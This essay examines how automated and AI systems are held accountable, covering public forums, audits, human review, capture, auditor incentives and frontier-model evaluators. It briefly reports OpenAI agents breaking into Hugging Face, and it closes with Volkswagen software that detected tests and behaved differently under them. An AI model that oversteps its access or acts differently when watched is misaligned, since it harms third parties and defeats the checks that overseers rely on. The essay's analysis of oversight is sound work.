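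Even a full explanation may not satisfy the person who receives it. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) considers a bank that refuses a loan and says its model has predicted well in the past. The applicant may doubt that such models should judge people at all. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards settle the matter, but if the applicant's standards do, anyone can veto even the fairest system.

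Binns's answer is public reason, the idea that rules must be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people share. In an example he borrows from Estlund, a government couldn't justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope really knew God's will. Similarly, a bank that can say only that a neural network produced the score may have given no justification. Public reason also rules out some complaints. Someone who used to get housing easily because landlords favoured his religion can't object when a corrected scoring system removes that advantage.

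Shared principles rule out some policies but often allow several others. A defender of the current fraud setting can appeal to protecting public money, and a defender of the stricter one can appeal to protecting innocent people. Widely shared principles can also contain a society's prejudices. Binns's test is therefore better at rejecting bad justifications than at choosing between good ones, and people still need some procedure to choose.

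### Consent or contest

Philip Pettit argues that people's lasting ability to contest what government does keeps it from being arbitrary. He doubts that consent can make power legitimate, because nobody consents to every rule and a majority can consent to rules that ruin everyone else. His test is whether some people can interfere in others' lives at will. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could change his mind and the slave couldn't stop him. A welfare agency that is usually right but that nobody can challenge has a similar power over the people who depend on it.

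*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Pettit's standard and five others to six existing ways of governing AI. For American courts that use software to predict reoffending, Rost rated both legitimacy and freedom from domination as "strained". Defendants can't inspect the software and can contest its use only through general appeals. But Rost rated the authorities' power to correct the software as "adequate", because states can restrict or replace it. Officials can therefore have control over a system without the people it affects being able to challenge it. Across all six cases, legitimacy and freedom from domination were under strain more consistently than the power to correct. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

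Minorities have the most to gain from a right to contest decisions. Cohen and Suzor draw on Pettit's point that the majority may overlook a threat to an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment, when only a small group experiences that threat. Katyal wants judicial or quasi-judicial review of AI for a similar reason. American constitutional theory has long held that courts should most closely scrutinize laws that burden minorities whom the political process fails to protect, and Katyal argues that systems trained on unrepresentative data create the same need for scrutiny.

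The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that a consensus always excludes someone. In her view, conflicts over values are permanent, and democracy should let opponents contest them as legitimate adversaries. A forum that calls its consensus reasonable makes those who still disagree look unreasonable. Cohen and Suzor add that a forum can also exclude people through its choice of participants, by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, or by expecting everyone to argue as if in an academic seminar.

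Random selection doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a country with five million adults picks 60 of them to discuss the fraud model. The 100,000 claimants are 2% of adults, so there is a 30% chance that the panel includes none of them. There is only about a 6% chance that it includes any of the 4,950 honest people who lost their payments. Organisers can reserve seats for such people only if they already know the group exists.

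Deliberative democrats reply that contestation needs a forum in which reasons count. If challenges succeed through pressure alone, a vendor with ten lawyers will win more often than a claimant with none. Pettit largely agrees, since he wants the bodies that hear challenges to decide them on their merits. Mouffe's objection is harder to accommodate. Still, someone who complains that a panel wrongly left out claimants is giving a reason she expects others to accept, so even this complaint depends on people being willing to listen. The panel may still refuse to listen, which is a good argument for keeping lawsuits, elections and protest available alongside it.

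### Public forums on AI

In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for Claude, a list of principles for training the model. Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, using an online tool called Polis. Participants could vote on one another's statements and add their own, but they didn't discuss them face to face. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution, roughly half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

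Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and the organisers favoured statements with support in every group. The score they used roughly multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, so a group of 200 people counts about as much as a group of 800.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
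| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |
| C | 10% | 95% | 27% | 0.10 |

B beats A even though A has more support overall, so the large group can't simply outvote the small one. But C scores lowest, and it might be a protection that only the small group needs. The method stops a majority from imposing its views, but it doesn't make the majority respond to a minority's needs, which is close to what Mouffe would predict. The public constitution did not include statements that divided the groups, such as one about giving priority to marginalised communities.

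The participants had no power over Anthropic, which decided what to do with their work. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Meta's forum on generative AI, also in 2023, involved more deliberation. In small online groups, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the issues and put questions to experts, but Meta kept control of its products. The Belgian government organised a similar forum in early 2024, in which 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends to discuss AI and made advisory recommendations.

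In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its written rules, adopted some changes and declined others. Participants gave their judgements individually, so the exercise was closer to a survey than an assembly. Earlier that summer, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had announced a joint forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere and PayPal. Involving several companies makes it harder for any one to control the agenda, but their participation was voluntary.

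Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs mostly hold quick consultations on narrow questions, and seldom involve the public in deciding what to build. The company usually chooses the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Joshua Cohen argues that parties won't accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can escape the result. His example is a firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere and so has little reason to deliberate seriously with workers about labour standards. An AI company that can ignore a forum's recommendations without consequence is in much the same position.

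A legislature could give a panel more power without letting its 60 members write the law. It could require the welfare agency to adopt the fraud-model setting the panel chose or, within three months, publish its reasons for refusing. Courts could enforce the deadline, and legislators could overrule the agency if its reasons were poor.

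## The case against relying on such checks

A check is worth having only if it makes the operator behave differently. Some critics say it usually doesn't, and that audits, human reviewers and consultations make bad systems look respectable. Others say checks do constrain operators, but cost too much or protect large companies from small rivals. Both complaints could be true, since an audit that barely affects a large company might ruin a small one.

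### Audits of paperwork

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. In *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), he argued that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver. An auditor can't watch an organisation make thousands of decisions, so she checks its internal controls by looking at whether it has written procedures and whether its records show that staff followed them. The organisation then has a reason to produce good records whether or not its work is good.

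Suppose the agency with the fraud model tells caseworkers to review every flag before they suspend a payment, and to tick a box afterwards. An auditor pulls 300 files of suspended claimants and finds the box ticked in 297. She can truthfully report 99% compliance, although about 254 of the 300 claimants are honest. Power described two ways audits go wrong. In decoupling, the agency keeps records for the auditor while the real work carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, for instance when managers start to judge caseworkers by the number of boxes they tick. Power also argued that scandals seldom discredit auditing, because people blame the particular auditor and demand stricter audits.

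If this is true of automated decisions, anyone who reinvestigates the files should find that error rates are only weakly related to audit scores. Scores should rise over the years while wrongful suspensions do not fall, and serious harms should keep emerging after auditors have approved the controls.

Defenders can answer that an auditor who reinvestigates a random sample of decisions is examining conduct. Records also help claimants, who can hardly contest a decision that left no trace. Power is less pessimistic about auditing than the book's reputation suggests. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses critics who found no mechanism in the original argument that would make these effects persist. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) answers them with a model based on the trail of records that organisations create for auditors. The model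 implies that auditing doesn't inherently undermine value and may add to it.

### Human reviewers as cover

Many governments allow automated decisions on condition that a person reviews them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

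Green found little evidence that reviewers can do what these policies ask. People tend to follow incorrect advice from software and overrule correct advice. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

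Green's second criticism is that the promise of review lets agencies adopt tools that nobody would trust on their own. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is meant to improve sentencing and can't do so without changing some sentences.

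A caseworker who reviewed the fraud model's flags perfectly would reverse 85% of them. Green would say that an agency needing so many reversals should improve the model or stop using it. If caseworkers in practice cleared only a tenth of the honest people flagged, 4,455 would still have their payments suspended with a caseworker's signature.

A human signature on a decision also determines who gets the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the software vendors blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

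If Green's account is right, adding reviewers will barely reduce errors, agencies will cite the reviewers when defending doubtful tools, and after a scandal junior staff will face discipline more often than the people who bought the software.

Some evidence favours human review. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, and reviewers do better when they have to write down a provisional decision before they see the software's. These reviewers also work for the operator, so their failures are weaker evidence about auditors or courts. Green wants more outside control. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and win democratic approval before using it. But a favourable audit could give false comfort, as human review can, especially if courts began to defer to audited agencies.

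### Uses to refuse

Green thinks no form of human oversight could make Detroit's facial recognition acceptable, and supports banning police use of the technology, as several American jurisdictions have done. On this view, an audit measures how well a system works, but the real question is whether anyone should use it. An auditor who helped the police reduce false matches would also make it easier for them to track people who have done nothing wrong. The EU's AI Act already bans a few uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring.

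Evidence can test only part of this argument. If the argument is right, the harms its supporters object to should persist or grow after auditors confirm that errors are rare and affect all groups equally. We would also expect audits to lead to repairs much more often than to withdrawal of the system, even where the whole project is the problem.

Advocates of audits reply that people need evidence to decide what to ban. Green's objection to Detroit's system relies partly on *Gender Shades*, the outside audit that exposed high error rates on darker-skinned faces. If the system is banned, someone with access also has to check that the police have stopped using it. Still, if the right answer is to scrap the system, an auditor who may only recommend improvements can't give a legislature that advice.

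### The legal minimum

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people." One reason is that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they assess a system simply to satisfy the law, a conclusion that Jefferson Public Radio attributes to the group's guidance. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a co-author, adds that assessors then find it harder to win support within a company for deeper changes.

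Competition among auditors could make audits less rigorous. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl predicts that private auditors will apply only the minimum rules the government sets and compete on speed and price, because companies will prefer auditors who do so.

Suppose three of ten companies each spend 100 days a year on outside testing and the other seven spend none. A law then requires 40 days, and every company does exactly that. Total testing rises from 300 days to 400, but the three careful companies test less than half as much as before. If those three also build the most dangerous systems, the public may be worse off.

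Researchers could test this by comparing what companies examined before and after a law took effect. If the guidance is right, testing should cluster at the legal minimum, the most thorough companies should cut back, and few assessments should lead to changes the law doesn't require.

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models for show, to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. A voluntary scheme also leaves out the seven companies that did nothing. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document was a sign that no regulation would follow for now. In *The White House Wants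 to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) had objected to an earlier plan for government review because reviewers might have no power to stop a release.

The Center for Democracy and Technology proposes adding other tools to audits. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. An audit requirement would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork if it included at least a random sample of decisions and a duty to correct what the auditor found.

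### What delay costs

Critics who think checks are too burdensome start from the failings of human officials. Two caseworkers may decide identical claims differently, and neither may be able to explain why. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, advise agencies to ask whether an AI tool is likely to outperform the process it would replace. A flawed model may still be an improvement by that standard, and people suffer from the old process while the agency waits for approval to use the model.

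Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, recommend "measured optimism" about machine learning in government. They expect its sensible use to make decisions more accurate and efficient and to reduce human bias. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, adds that it might even serve democratic accountability better than present arrangements do. Green's evidence about judges also fits this view, since people who override software in a biased way may make its results less fair. Green accepts that software can predict better than officials, but notes that many of the systems governments use have had high error rates.

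The harm from delay is easy to calculate if we know how many errors the current process and its replacement would make. Suppose caseworkers wrongly suspend 9,000 honest people a year and the fraud model would suspend 4,950. Delaying the launch four months for an audit would then lead to 1,350 extra wrongful suspensions. But if the audit found a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for three years, and fixing it halved the model's wrongful suspensions, the audit would prevent 7,425. The audit is worth the delay if the chance of finding such a fault is above about 18%.

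The delay argument holds only if the software makes fewer serious errors than the officials it replaces, on the same cases and before outsiders have corrected it. Reviews before launch must also seldom find faults large enough to justify the wait.

Defenders of audits can point out that someone has to establish the first fact, and a vendor's word is poor evidence for it. Software can also repeat one mistake across the whole caseload, while a caseworker's misreading affects only her own files. An agency can shorten the delay by starting in a few offices and auditing the results there. Coglianese and Lehr don't argue for removing safeguards either, and they want officials to keep ways of engaging empathically with the public.

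### Secrets and access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of security risk that come with letting outsiders inspect a system. An evaluator might steal a model, tamper with it, learn how to get around its safeguards or expose something by accident. A thief might use the evaluator's login, or the evaluator's access might continue after the evaluation ends. If each evaluator had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, ten evaluators would have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one that year.

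Hurel and colleagues rate these risks for six types of access. Their ratings are informed judgements based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, rather than counts of past leaks. If outside access is a major danger, we would expect investigators to trace a substantial share of real thefts and leaks to evaluators, and the damage to be worse where evaluators had deeper access.

Defenders of outside evaluators can argue that they add little to the risk of leaks from a company's own staff. If 1,000 employees already have similar access and an evaluator is no more likely to leak than an employee, six evaluators raise the expected number of leaks by at most 0.6%. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, also think companies and evaluators can manage the risk. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access the task requires, for a limited time, and making both sides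 responsible for security.

Rules that protect secrets can also discourage people from helping evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

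### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticized Amodei's November proposals for audits, embedded evaluators and government power to block AI models as regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. A $5 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 25% at one that earns $20 million.

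*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative American site Townhall, makes the charge of regulatory capture against a September essay by Dario Amodei that called for audits and outside evaluators. It compares the capture it warns of to the airlines' capture of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. It favors product liability instead, whose cost depends on the harm a product does. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

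Supporters of the proposals answer the cost argument by exempting small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the FRONTIER Act would require continuing review by licensed verifiers only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The newsletter's larger concern is a shortage of verifiers, since a long wait for one could work like a ban. The bill would require a government watchdog to examine the market for verifiers every year.

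Exemptions also have a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Anthropic proposes eventually defining the covered models by what they can do. That would cover capable small models, but it could also extend the rules to the small companies that have them.

The airline comparison fits some checks much better than others. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep a new company out of the market, which an auditor who only publishes a report cannot do. Amodei's proposal to let government block models would create a power closer to the Board's, and large companies would have more to gain from influencing whoever held it. Liability has a different weakness, since victims must know what harmed them before they can sue, and a claimant who receives a suspension letter may not know that software selected her.

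Large companies' support for audits is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a company that feared its own products would also ask for audits. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of new competitors after an audit law took effect, compared with similar markets without one. If there were capture, legislators would also tend to keep the clauses large companies wanted and drop those that cost the companies money. Townhall complained that the September essay never mentioned product liability, but Amodei's November proposals would keep that liability in place.

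Companies can also influence the rules through their expertise. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments often don't know what to ask about AI and need the industry's help to regulate it. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project replies that governments should collect as much information from companies as possible but not let them write the rules. In its guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. It also notes that the industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

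## Can auditors find the truth and report it?

An audit can fail because the auditor misses a fault, or finds it and doesn't report it. Critics expect auditors to stay quiet wherever the company being audited hires them, since a harsh report may lose them the next contract. Advocates reply that better rules on hiring and payment would lead auditors to report honestly. Economists tested this reply in an experiment on factories in western India, and the results supported it. However, those auditors measured smoke and wastewater, which is much easier than measuring the safety of an AI model.

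### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. The system followed the auditee-pays model, in which the audited body chooses and pays its auditor. It had strong safeguards on paper. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

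*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

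The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new audit system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

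Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles.

| Particle readings at plants under the old system | Auditors reported | Engineers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
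| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

An invented reading just under the limit keeps the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean. If plants had really been aiming for the limit and just meeting it, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

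The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one plant to another). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

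The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result. Part of the estimated effect comes from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had a history of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

### Why the parts can't be separated

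A government that wanted to save money by copying only part of the reform wouldn't know which part to choose. Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to do little on their own. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still picks her, the plant can look for a lenient one. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will skip the tests, even if a regulator assigned her. And a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks her work.

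Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling from season to season, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the pay scheme started. There was no such jump at plants under the old system. Paying for accuracy therefore probably made auditors more honest, but this comparison is weaker than the main experiment because something else might have changed between the two years.

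### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an auditor gains an amount *G* by reporting a dirty plant as clean. Inspectors re-check one audit in five, always recognise a false report, and impose a penalty *P*. Lying then costs her 0.2 × *P* on average, so it is unprofitable only if *P* is more than five times *G*. If she gains 20,000 rupees, the penalty has to exceed 100,000, more than twice her fee for the audit. If the inspectors recognise only half of the false reports they re-check, the penalty has to exceed 200,000.

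A regulator can deter more lying with a few re-checks if one proven lie has consequences for all of an auditor's work. If each plant has a 20% chance of a visit from inspectors, an auditor who lies about ten plants has an 89% chance that they will visit at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If she would then lose her licence, the threat is enough to deter her when the licence is worth at least about 12% more to her than her total gain from the ten lies. Gujarat applied the same principle when it paid auditors for accuracy. An auditor's results on the re-checked readings set her fee for every audit, so falling from the top group to the bottom one would have cost her 175,000 rupees over ten audits.

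When clients choose their auditors, *G*, the gain from lying, includes all the future work that a reputation for leniency brings in. For a small firm with one very large client, that could be most of its income. A fine of five times that amount would bankrupt the firm, so a regulator couldn't collect it. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client reduces the gain, and is therefore more practical than raising the penalty.

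Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. The Gujarat audits had two advantages that software audits often lack. The engineers could repeat a measurement with the same equipment at the same outlet, which left little room to dispute the right answer. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment.

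### New York's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain kinds of software in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The law leaves employers to pay their own auditors.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but under Local Law 144 an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

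In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing documents don't prove that most of these employers broke the law. An employer may not use such software, may have emailed its notice to applicants, or may have put its report on a page the students couldn't find.

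An employer that published no audit report may also have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. The rules cover software whose score or ranking an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one of them need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score, which outsiders can't see. If the law covered 10% of the 391 employers, the 18 published reports would represent nearly half of those covered. If it covered 60%, they would represent about 8%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for when the public can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

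Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may treat groups that equally, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Those employers would have had good reason to, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that thought it had a 1% chance of paying the full fine would expect to lose only $5,475.

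Most employers rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's model or training data. An auditor can calculate the ratios from past applications but may have no way to find out why one is low.

Local Law 144 also had nothing like Gujarat's re-checks until the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found one breach. In December 2025 the Comptroller reported at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the publication of results and the independence of the auditors, according to Timko and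 Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review covered only companies that had published audits, so it doesn't show whether the hundreds that hadn't were complying.

The department said in its defence that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. In June 2025 its commissioner had told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the law, and that few people complained (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

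The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all 17 possible breaches. Better auditors couldn't fill this gap, because an employer that skips the audit has little to fear unless an applicant notices and complains.

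The city has since expanded the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million. It also describes a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. The department's $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September 2026 concerned workers' pay. With the new staff, the department could repeat employers' bias calculations if it were willing to look for breaches without waiting for complaints.

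### Evaluators who hope to be invited back

Evaluators of the most advanced AI models also worry about losing access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a company faces this pressure, because it can't do the work if the company stops giving it access.

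In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards to protect evaluators' independence. They urged AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and who disclose and work to limit their conflicts of interest. They also asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access that the companies' own safety staff have.

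As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. A new evaluator may therefore need Anthropic's approval for its early reports before it can criticise the company freely.

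OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval over whole reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A person familiar with past dealings said that trade secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four groups would assess its internal models and safety measures. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or commercial reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Another group, Transluce, may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued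 OpenAI, but these restrictions appear in the published terms of the assessments.

An evaluator can also have access but too little time to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI investigating. They reported having so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A longer stay or a larger team might have solved that problem, but higher pay or a guarantee of editorial freedom would not have.

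### Paying from a common fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares today's arrangements to the market for bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a low grade could lose the business to a rival, and many bonds with the highest grade later collapsed. Siegel-Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay AI evaluators, a proposal Anthropic has also endorsed.

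Some research supports the comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Even so, governments were slow to change who pays. Five years after the crisis, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered outside auditors' incentives. The United States had introduced oversight of accounting firms and limited what else they could sell to clients. But Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the country's financial regulator had testified in favor of it.

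A common fund would not remove the incentive to please a company that still chooses its own evaluator.

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays her | What could still make her lenient or uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | She wants the next contract, and a name for leniency attracts other clients |
| The company | A common fund | She still wants the company to choose her again |
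| A public body | The company, at a fixed fee | The company may offer her other work, or limit what she sees |
| A public body, at random | A common fund, with re-checks | The company may limit what she sees |

The last arrangement is the closest to Gujarat's, but it is hard to apply to the most advanced AI. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, so an auditor could offend one plant and still expect plenty of work. Only a handful of groups can evaluate frontier models, and they work with only a handful of companies. A regulator that assigned evaluators at random would soon send each one back to a company it had criticised, which could then restrict its access. Assignment would therefore work much better if evaluators also had a legal right to the access they need. A regulator could copy Gujarat's rules almost directly for hiring software and benefits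 systems, because many more auditors are competent to examine them.

A more basic difficulty, CNBC reports, is that nobody has settled where the money for evaluators should come from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators, most of them nonprofits, need a viable business model. The Gujarat experiment could draw on research funds, but a permanent scheme would need a compulsory levy or public money, because a company that contributes voluntarily can threaten to stop.

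### Systems that behave differently under test

Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance. A manager could run the filters harder that day, and an honest auditor would then record a low reading that was accurate only during the visit. Duflo and colleagues recognised this and expected that, if anything, it would make the improvement in auditors' honesty look smaller than it was.

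Volkswagen used software to play the same trick on American regulators, who tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a standard sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, the company's diesel cars carried software that recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The laboratory staff had no reason to lie and their instruments worked, so paying them differently would not have helped.

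Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring cars' emissions in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned them to test diesel cars on American roads, and expected the results to show how clean such cars could be. In 2013 the researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on highways and city streets. Two Volkswagens emitted between about 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both passed when Californian officials tested them in a laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

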